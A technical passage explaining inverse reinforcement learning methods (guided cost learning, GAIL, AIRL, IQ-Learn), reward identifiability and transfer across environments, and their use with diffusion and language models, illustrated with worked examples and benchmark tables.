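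−∇L = E_E[∇r] − E_mix[w ∇r] / E_mix[w], with w = exp(r) / m.

Guided cost learning follows the same gradient, with these weights, to increase the likelihood. The two gradients agree only if the learner treats m as fixed when differentiating the estimate of log Z. This is standard in importance sampling, where m describes how the samples were drawn, not the reward.

For the generator, Finn and colleagues add together two common GAN losses, log(1 − D) and −log D:

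E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[log q − log p_r] = −E_q[r] − H(q) + log Z.

Z is fixed during this update, so the generator maximises reward plus entropy, as the sampler does in the max-min problem.

The proof requires a sampler whose density the learner can evaluate, such as a robot controller with Gaussian noise. Typical image generators don't meet this requirement. If outcomes are random, the transition probabilities appear in both p_r and q and cancel. The remaining trajectory model is the one from the risky shortcut, which assigns too much probability to gambles.

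### One round with three routes

Suppose the driver's reward is −θ × time, with θ = 0 at the start, and the sampler is uniform. Every exp(r) is 1 and every m is one third, so the best Z is 3, the correct value. The driver's trips average 1.4 minutes and the sampler's average 2.0. Because all the weights are equal, the mix averages 1.7, and the gradient is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3.

The exact MaxEnt gradient at this point is 0.6. The discriminator's gradient is half as large because half the trips in the mix are the driver's own, and the weights do not correct for this. If m used the driver's true shares instead of p_r, the weights would correct for it and the gradient would be 0.6. The discriminator's gradient therefore matches guided cost learning's estimate, not the exact gradient. Differentiating m as well, with Z fixed, would give −0.55 and move θ in the wrong direction.

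A step of size 1 takes θ to 0.3. The optimal sampler for this reward takes the three routes on 44, 32 and 24 per cent of trips, averaging 1.80 minutes. The next gradient is 0.20, again half the exact value. As long as the sampler stays optimal for the current reward, the factor of one half only makes the steps smaller, and training still ends at θ = 1.06.

### Energy-based models and fixed samplers

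The proof does not depend on τ being a trajectory, so Finn and colleagues propose the same method for energy-based models in general. Researchers usually estimate Z for these models by sampling with a Markov chain, which can take a very long time to move between separate clusters of likely outcomes. A trained generator could replace the chain. Kim and Bengio had already tried this for images, but they did not evaluate the generator's density, so their estimate of Z is correct only once the generator samples correctly from the model.

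The classification loss also works better than the plain max-min objective when the sampler does not keep up with the reward. It has a finite optimum even with a fixed uniform sampler, because an extreme reward makes the classifier assign high probability to the wrong label for some trips. If each route has its own free reward, that optimum reproduces the driver's 70, 20 and 10 per cent exactly.

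With only one parameter, the best fit under the uniform sampler is θ = 1.025 instead of 1.06, and the trained Z is 0.539, while the true sum is 0.534. Finn and colleagues call their estimate of Z unbiased for any generator, but this holds only if the weights use the correct data density. The current model's density is correct only if the model already fits the data.

Training such a discriminator against a fixed sampler is an older method called noise-contrastive estimation. In that method the learned model is part of the discriminator, whereas in a GAN it is the generator (*NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow, 2017). Goodfellow and colleagues note that learning from fixed noise slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. If the sampler improves along with the reward, the classification stays hard enough to be informative.

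### Imitation without a reward

Someone who only wants a robot to copy a demonstrator may not need a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived a method that goes straight to the policy, known as GAIL. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, allow any function of state and action as the reward, and subtract a convex penalty ψ(r) to prevent overfitting:

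max over r, min over π { E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H_c(π) − ψ(r) }.

The next step replaces policies with occupancy measures. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s).

Apart from the discounting, the forward pass computed the same quantity for the taxi drivers. The expected return is Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in ρ_π. Each valid occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, which one recovers by dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over the actions in s. The valid measures form a convex set on which causal entropy is concave, so Ho and Ermon can swap the max and the min:

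min over π { −H_c(π) + max over r [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] }.

The inner maximum measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the demonstrator's, and the penalty ψ determines how. Without a penalty, any difference makes the maximum infinite, so the policy must match the demonstrator exactly. Exact matching is a bad idea with a small sample, because the learner could never visit a state missing from the demonstrations. If ψ allows only linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the inner maximum is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This distance can miss differences that the features do not capture.

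Ho and Ermon choose a penalty that adapts to the demonstrations. For positive rewards it is

ψ(r) = E_E[r − log(1 − exp(−r))],

and it is infinite otherwise. Substituting it cancels E_E[r] and leaves E_E[log(1 − exp(−r))] − E_π[r]. Now write D for 1 − exp(−r), and the inner problem becomes

max over D { E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] },

which is the GAN discriminator's objective, applied to single steps instead of whole trajectories. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) Working with steps has a practical advantage, since Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that whole-trajectory discriminators learn very poorly.

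When the occupancy measures are scaled to add to one, the value of this maximum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus log 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, even if one distribution assigns zero probability to outcomes the other includes. The divergence between the driver's three routes and a uniform sampler is 0.075.

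GAIL repeatedly runs the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one reinforcement learning step on the reward −log(1 − D), with a limit on how much the policy can change. It needs no model of the dynamics. The proof relied on unrestricted rewards and policies to swap max and min, so it does not cover the neural networks that GAIL trains. Later work still adds safeguards. For example, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses old samples, updates its discriminator several times per policy step and clips extreme rewards.

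### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The comparison included behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and feature matching with linear rewards. These are the average scores with the smallest sets of demonstrations on five of the tasks:

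| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance in almost every setting. Feature matching, which uses linear rewards, did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant. The exception for GAIL was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below the random policy's −43.2, while behavioural cloning did well. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on the other eight tasks, so the maximum entropy part of the derivation played no role in those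 results.

The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training on Humanoid took 75 million simulated steps, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to the number needed to train the expert from the true reward. Guided cost learning needs far fewer steps because it fits local models of the dynamics.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

If GAIL succeeds completely, D is one half everywhere and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 for every state and action. Every policy then earns the same total reward over a fixed number of steps. A perfect fit therefore produces the degenerate reward that Ng and Russell warned about. *f-IRL* (2020) makes this objection to GAIL and several related methods.

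Stopping training earlier does not help much. Before the policy matches the demonstrator, D depends on the ratio of ρ_E to ρ_π, so the reward describes how the demonstrator differs from the current policy. With a uniform sampler, the three routes get rewards of 1.13, 0.47 and 0.26. As the sampler approaches the driver's shares, all three rewards approach 0.69, although the driver's preferences have not changed. Rawat and Rust add that occupancy measures depend on the transition probabilities, so such a reward also depends on the training environment.

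Like GAIL's discriminator, the structured discriminator outputs one half at the end of training. But its log-odds are r − log Z − log q, and the learner can evaluate q, so the reward r is still available as a separate network. GAIL's discriminator has no separate reward network. Recovering the demonstrator's occupancy measure from its output D would require the policy's occupancy measure, which a learner can sample from but usually can't evaluate.

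Another option is to put the reward in the generator. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Kaji and colleagues that adjusts the parameters of an economic model until a classifier cannot distinguish the model's simulated data from real data. For IRL, the generator would be the soft-optimal policy for a reward with parameters θ, so the discriminator could be free-form. With a logistic discriminator and a correct model, the estimates are as precise as possible in large samples. However, the learner must find the soft-optimal policy for each θ it tries.

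### Realistic samples or every mode

A learner who can evaluate q could also fit the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training may still be worthwhile when the policy is too simple to match the demonstrator.

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle one metre to the left or one metre to the right, equally often, with a standard deviation of 10 cm on each side. The policy has to be a single normal distribution. Maximum likelihood centres it on the obstacle with a standard deviation of about a metre, so 38 per cent of its passes come within half a metre of the obstacle's centre, where the driver almost never goes. Adversarial training instead uses maximum likelihood to fit a flexible reward, which scores both sides high and the middle low. It then trains the policy to minimise the reverse KL divergence to the distribution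 that the reward defines. The policy settles on one side and passes safely every time.

The argument depends on the reward being more flexible than the policy, because a limited reward would also blur the two sides together. Finn and colleagues think this is usually easy to arrange, since a function that scores behaviour is easier to design than one that generates it. Overly simple policies are also common. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the policy is often Gaussian in each state.

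This probably doesn't explain the success of adversarial methods. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that GANs trained on the forward KL still produce sharp images and leave out modes. GANs often leave out more modes than their capacity requires, whereas reverse KL favours including as many as the model can represent. Goodfellow therefore attributes the missing modes to a defect in the training procedure.

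Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested the explanation on simulated robots by comparing behavioural cloning with two adversarial methods that differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, the reverse-KL method 8,043 and the forward-KL method 7,924. On Ant the scores were 82, 6,024 and 6,607. The direction made little difference, so most of the gain over cloning must come from something the adversarial methods share. Both match the states the demonstrator visits as well as the actions. Cloning matches only the actions, so a small mistake can take the robot to a state where it has no data, and further mistakes follow. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't reject the mode-seeking argument, because testing it properly would require demonstrators who do the same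 task in several distinct ways.

When the argument does apply, a policy that always passes on the right drives well but predicts the demonstrator's behavior poorly. The missing variety can also make the learned reward less accurate. If q is nearly zero for passes on the left, the structured discriminator classifies them all as demonstrations, with D close to 1 across a very wide range of rewards. The classification loss then provides almost no information about how good passing on the left is.

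## An ant that loses two legs: whether the learned reward transfers

Finn and colleagues used guided cost learning to learn a reward for pouring, but the reward worked much less well when they reused it for a new cup position. Fu, Luo and Levine set a harder test by changing the robot's body. Their algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), learns a reward from demonstrations by the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that runs forwards. They then disable and shorten the ant's two front legs and use the learned reward to train a new policy for the damaged ant. The old gait no longer works, so the new policy has to find another way to move forwards.

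In a simpler test, a point has to reach a goal by going round a wall. The way round is on the left during training and on the right afterwards. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these scores, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Reward depends on | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level guided cost learning | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
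| Trajectory-level guided cost learning | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only the state-only version of AIRL got the damaged ant moving. The ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant runs sideways. In the maze, the learned reward was almost as good as the true one, but the transfer to the damaged ant was only partial. Trained on the learned reward, the ant scored 41 per cent of what the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieved with the true reward.

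We can learn little about transfer from trajectory-level guided cost learning, the adversarial version from Finn and colleagues' second paper, because it also failed on an ordinary ant, scoring 461 against 1,239 for AIRL and 1,359 for GAIL. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so its row gives the score for a reused policy. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in what the reward may depend on.

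### Classifying single steps

AIRL's discriminator looks at one step at a time instead of a whole trajectory. In its simplest form it is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)],

where f is a neural network and π is the current policy. As in the trajectory version, the policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which here equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so it maximises f plus entropy.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator's, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Then exp(f) must equal the demonstrator's action probability, so

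f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this is the soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which compares the value of an action, including later rewards, with the value of the state. Pushing off with a front leg has a high advantage for an intact ant because the leg works, and f stays high for that action after the leg stops working.

A short calculation shows how badly this reward transfers. Use log π_E(a | s) as the reward in any environment with the same states and actions, and try V = 0 in the soft recursion:

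log Σ exp(log π_E(a | s) + γ · 0) = log 1 = 0.

The guess works for any transition probabilities, so the soft-optimal policy for this reward is always the demonstrator's old policy, and training on the reward in a new environment amounts to copying that policy. This fits the scores above, where AIRL with a state-action reward did about as badly as GAIL's reused policy.

In the example of the driver with three routes, suppose roadworks divert the direct road so that it ends at junction B, still after 1 minute. Both roads out of home now lead to the same place in the same time, so a driver who cares only about travel time would take each on half of trips. But log π_E is −0.38 for the diverted road and −1.15 for the other, so using it as the reward still predicts that the driver takes the diverted road on 68 per cent of trips.

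### Potential shaping

The reward log π_E is one of many that fit the old behaviour perfectly. Potential shaping produces others. Choose any function φ of the state and let

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policy is optimal, and Gleave and Toyer extend the result to soft-optimal policies. Let Q and V be the soft values under r, and try V′(s) = V(s) − φ(s) for the new reward. Then

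Q′(s, a) = E[r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γV(s′) − γφ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − φ(s).

Subtracting φ(s) from every action's value lowers the log of the sum of exponentials by φ(s), which gives V − φ, as guessed. The guess therefore satisfies the soft recursion, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The new policy is exp(Q′ − V′). The φ terms cancel, leaving exp(Q − V), which is the old policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy in a known environment. Pick any function v of the state, and there is exactly one reward that makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

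r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a].

With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 unknown values. The policy has only 80 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add to one, so the 20 values of v remain free. More demonstrations in the same environment can't determine them.

Setting v to zero gives the trivial reward, log π. This reward explains the ant's gait as a preference for those leg movements, regardless of where they take the ant.

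Shaping does no harm in a new environment if the learner recalculates φ(s′) from the actual next state. A learned reward that depends only on s and a causes trouble, because it includes the value φ had at the next state in the old environment.

### Splitting off the value function

AIRL's final form splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The shaping term h can absorb the value function during training. Afterwards the learner discards h and trains new policies on the reward term g alone. On a road network, h has to approximate log Z(s), which the backward pass calculated for the taxi drivers.

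The split alone isn't enough, because if g also depends on the action, it can represent the whole advantage with h equal to zero.

When the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and outcomes are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting f equal to it and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so V − h must be the same for every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, an assumption known as decomposability, then h equals V up to a constant, and so g equals r up to a constant.

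Fu and colleagues checked this on small random problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward.

### How safe the assumptions are

Deterministic outcomes matter because f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) depends only on the states where a step starts and ends. Suppose two shortcuts from the same state lead to the same place, but one works half the time and the other works nine times in ten. After a successful trip, f gives both the same score, although the demonstrator strongly prefers the second. Gleave and Toyer point out that in such cases the advantage may not equal any function of s and s′. AIRL must also reach the global optimum, which is not guaranteed.

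The state-only assumption excludes many natural rewards. A taxi driver's reward depends on the road taken, and guided cost learning penalized its robot for using torque. The restriction can also hurt ordinary imitation. On the simulated HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

Fu and colleagues defend the restriction with a three-state example. From the start state, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Returning to the start gives a reward of 1 from A and −1 from B. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions later swap destinations, an agent with this second reward keeps choosing a and receives −1 under the original reward on every round.

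*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) drops the restriction and learns a reward for states and actions, with a shaping term based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Such a method can still transfer well, but Cao and colleagues' formula implies that the demonstrations alone didn't determine its reward. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), adversarial methods generally can't resolve this ambiguity without an extra assumption such as state-only rewards.

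Decomposability can fail in ordinary environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring cell of the other colour, so no state leads to both a white cell and a black one. Adding γ to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1 from that of every black cell is then a form of shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged. If the agent later gains the ability to stay put, it can stay on a white cell and collect the added reward forever. If the demonstrator had been able to stay put, all the cells would have been linked and the theorem would have ruled out this reward.

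Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard benchmarks, including simulated robots like the ant, satisfy the condition. The test on the disabled ant is evidence that AIRL can work there, but we can't cite the theorem as the reason.

Cao and colleagues also find that the original condition is stated too loosely for random outcomes. If the agent has only one action, we learn nothing about its reward by watching it, even if all states are linked. They prove that the condition is sufficient if, in every state, the available actions have at least as many independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

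### When an episode can end early

Recovering a reward up to an additive constant is harmless only if every trajectory has the same length. In the driver's network, the direct route uses one road and the others use two. Adding 1 to the reward of every road lowers the direct route's probability from 68 to 44 per cent, because this adds 2 to the total reward of each longer route and only 1 to that of the direct route.

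Many simulated robot tasks end as soon as the robot falls over, and Gleave and Toyer warn that this can distort benchmark results. Software often treats the reward after the end as zero, so a reward that is always positive encourages the robot to stay upright as long as possible, even if the learner has learned nothing about the task. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a fixed positive reward per step is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a one-legged robot. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so some of its success on Hopper may come from this bias. In a task that should end quickly, an always-positive reward would encourage the robot to delay finishing.

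AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but its training data leave out whatever follows the end of an episode, so it can't learn a reward for having finished. One could add an explicit final state and learn its reward. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length, and cite the "seals" suite for this purpose. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, a software library of imitation algorithms, uses that suite.

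### Watching the same agent in two environments

Seeing the demonstrator in a second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward to states. A simplified version of Rust's bus-engine problem, a standard example in economics, shows how. Each month an operator decides whether to replace a bus's engine, which is either new or worn. A new engine is worn a month later, and a replaced one is new the next month. With γ = 0.9, suppose the operator replaces 1 per cent of new engines and 20 per cent of worn ones. Two rewards that fit this behaviour exactly are:

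| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a new engine | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | −2 |
| Keep a new engine | 7.29 | 9.09 |
| Keep a worn engine | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| Worn engines replaced, current model | 20% | 20% |
| Worn engines replaced, longer-lasting model | 51% | 68% |

The last row gives predictions for better engines, half of which are still as good as new after a month. Here the two rewards lead to different predictions, so watching the operator run these engines too would show which reward is right.

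Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two soft-optimal agents who share a reward. If their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "enough" more plainly. Identification fails only if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward.

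Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Each state and action gives one linear equation in the two unknown value functions, v₁ and v₂:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two engines there are four equations and four unknowns, and the matrix has rank three, as required.

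Some parts of a reward can't be recovered from behaviour, however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A driver can't change whether it rains, so an extra penalty for every rainy minute has no effect on the driver's behaviour. The penalty matters for predictions only if the new environment lets the driver do something about the rain. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts yields the right policy in a third environment even though the reward isn't fully determined.

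### Rank with finite data

The rank test is pass or fail, and small estimation errors can change the result. Suppose the two engine models wear at the same rate, but we estimate from a finite sample that 1 per cent of the second model stay new. The estimated matrix then passes the test, although the second model provides no new information. Rolland and colleagues warn of this sensitivity and derive a separate condition for estimated transition probabilities.

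Passing the test correctly may not be enough to recover the reward accurately. To find how much more a new engine is worth than a worn one, the learner has to divide an estimated quantity by 0.9 times the share of engines that stay new. An error of 0.1 in the estimate becomes an error of 0.22 in the answer if that share is one half, and 11 if it is 1 per cent. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how well conditioned the equations are.

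Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the transfer conditions for known policies are met but a reward learned from finite data doesn't transfer. They replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two environments' sets of undetectable reward changes are. Learning from two experts in environments that differ enough by this measure guarantees transfer to any transition probabilities. Learning from a single expert guarantees transfer only for small changes to the original environment, so that guarantee doesn't cover an ant that loses two legs.

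### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to gather them in the environments that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose environments from a fixed set. The learner first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly picks the one where the expert's choices depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

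After the first phase, their bound on the worst loss across the set shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have additional error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this error.

The tests used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, and its score is 100 times its largest loss across 1,000 new environments. In the "uniform" sets, every pair of training environments differed strongly, while the "mixed" sets combined similar and dissimilar environments.

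| Method | Environments seen | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, taking turns | Several | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, two-phase choice | Several | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL, active choice from the start | Several | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. This counts against the usual claim that rewards transfer better than policies, but it agrees with the theory, in which a single environment leaves the reward undetermined. Training on several environments accounted for most of the improvement in the uniform sets, while the choice of environment mattered more in the mixed sets. Skipping the first phase worked best, although the proof requires that phase.

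In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking turns with 100 demonstrations. It often picked mazes whose goals were all walled off. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other cells are all worth the same. Villin and colleagues tested only small problems with linear rewards and a known level of randomness in the expert's choices, so nobody has yet shown that the method would help with a problem like the ant.

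### An action of known reward

Economists often want to predict how people will behave in a second environment where they can't observe them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated people's preferences under that tax and used the estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes.

A common solution is to assume that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor, is already known. Kang presents the result, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. If the anchor action a₀ has reward zero, the formula for log π gives

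V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

This is a linear equation for V, with the anchor's negative log-probability in place of a reward. Solving it determines the free function v, and Cao and colleagues' formula then gives every other reward. The method works even when the reward depends on actions and outcomes are random, and it needs only one environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea to other linear conditions on the reward. Its learner estimates the policy with a classifier and then solves the linear equation by regression.

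In the bus problem the natural anchor is replacement, since the price of an engine is known. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction. That is right for fitting the data, because some reward fits any observed policy whatever the anchor's value, but predictions depend on that value being correct. Setting the reward for replacement to zero in both states gives reward A. If replacing a worn engine costs 2 more, reward B is correct, and the operator would replace 68 per cent of worn engines under the longer-lasting model instead of the predicted 51. Invoices for past replacements could reveal the mistake, but the operator's current behaviour can't.

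## Diffusion and language models: the same max-min problem in generative models

The pictures used to train image generators and the text used to train language models are demonstrations without a reward. When MaxEnt IRL learns a reward from them, the generative model can serve as the sampler. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) compares solving for the best sampler at each gradient step with running a Markov chain to convergence.

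### An image as the end of a trajectory

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of corrections. It learns these corrections by reversing a path from image to noise, usually with 1,000 or more small steps. Yoon and colleagues point out that this is behavioural cloning, since the network learns to copy the correct step at each point of a demonstrated path. To save time, people often generate images in far fewer, larger steps. The model then reaches states unlike those in its training, and image quality falls.

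Yoon and colleagues use IRL to retrain the model for short runs. The state is the current picture x_t and the step number, and the action is the next picture. The policy is the diffusion model, which draws the next picture from a Gaussian distribution. The reward r(x_T) depends only on the final image, so the policy can take any route that ends in a realistic one. A second network supplies this reward, and the objective is

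max over r, min over π { E_data[r(x)] − E_π[r(x_T)] − H(x_T) }.

Each round generates images, raises the reward of real images relative to generated ones, and then improves the diffusion model on the new reward plus entropy.

### Estimating the entropy of the images

H(x_T) is the entropy of the final images alone. It is hard to compute because the probability of an image is a sum over all the paths that lead to it. The entropy of the whole path is easy to compute, but it is the wrong quantity because a model could take a different path every time and still produce the same image.

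The entropy of the path equals the entropy of the final image plus the remaining uncertainty about the path once the image is known. Any forecaster who guesses the path from the image has an expected log loss at least as large as that uncertainty. Subtracting the loss from the path entropy therefore gives a lower bound on H(x_T). Yoon and colleagues use a simple forecaster that guesses each picture from the next one, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation s_t. Apart from a constant, the bound is

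H(x_T) ≥ Σ H(x_{t+1} | x_t) − Σ E‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖² / (2s_t²).

The first sum depends only on how much noise the model adds at each step, and the model can learn this amount. The second sum penalises large jumps. A value network estimates the future total from any intermediate image, so the learner can improve one step at a time without backpropagating through the whole path.

For images, Yoon and colleagues depart from this derivation by training the value network with a fixed cost per step instead of the two sums, because the sums fluctuated early in training. They still use the sums to update the diffusion model.

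### Image quality in four and ten steps

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's features for generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Images and steps | Original model, many steps | Same model, few steps | After MaxEnt IRL | Without entropy and jump terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 3.21 (1,000 steps) | 35.85 | 3.19 | 3.77 |
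| ImageNet, 10 steps | 2.44 (79 steps) | 50.27 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 2.44 (79 steps) | 82.95 | 3.21 | 3.65 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ten steps now do as well as 1,000 did before. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on entropy, as the last column shows. The fixed step cost mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the FID rose to 5.18 without it. An earlier IRL method with the same starting model reached 4.82. The newer method did less well on larger pictures of bedrooms, with an FID of 5.93 in four steps, while a competing method reached 5.22 in two. The newer method also can't train a one-step generator, and its number of steps can't change after training.

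Entropy matters much more for the reward than for the images. Yoon and colleagues used the learned reward to detect defective objects in photographs, since a defective object should have a lower reward than a normal one. The reward ranked 97.0 per cent of such pairs correctly, but only 67.9 per cent without the entropy terms. Without entropy, the sampler draws only from places where the reward is currently highest, so training never corrects the reward elsewhere.

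### Text one token at a time

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The state and action fully determine the next state, so for a given prompt the trajectory and causal forms of MaxEnt IRL agree. The partition function is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

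Developers usually avoid this sum with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that maximises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the loss from cloning that grows with the square of the number of steps, and presents the max-min problem as an alternative.

### From rewards to Q-functions

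Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner minimisation by changing variables. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, starts from GAIL's max-min problem, including its penalty ψ(r), but searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. Any Q determines a soft value V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) and a reward

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The correspondence is one to one, so no rewards are lost. The best policy for this reward is already known to be exp(Q − V), and its return plus entropy, E_π[r] + H_c(π), is V(s₀). With E_E denoting a discounted sum over demonstrated steps, the problem becomes

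max over Q { E_E[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − V(s₀) − ψ(r) }.

Along any demonstration, the terms V(s) − γV(s′) add up to V(s₀), because each later value cancels. Substituting this sum for V(s₀) leaves

max over Q { E_E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − ψ(r) }.

Q − V is the log-probability of the demonstrated action, so without the penalty the objective is exactly behavioural cloning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the corresponding result for supervised fine-tuning and recovers a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model.

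Cloning alone does not determine a unique set of Q-values, so the penalty selects one. In the example of the three routes, adding the same number to every Q leaves the probabilities unchanged, so every such shift fits the driver's choices equally well. A very small penalty on squared rewards selects 0.45, −0.81 and −1.50, which are the logarithms of the driver's shares, shifted to average zero over the driver's trips.

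With continuous actions, the sum inside V becomes an integral, and Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate the best one. From one demonstration on a simulated humanoid, their method scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Hopper, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.99. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in a new environment.

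### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the method for language models as

minimise E_E[ −log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))² ].

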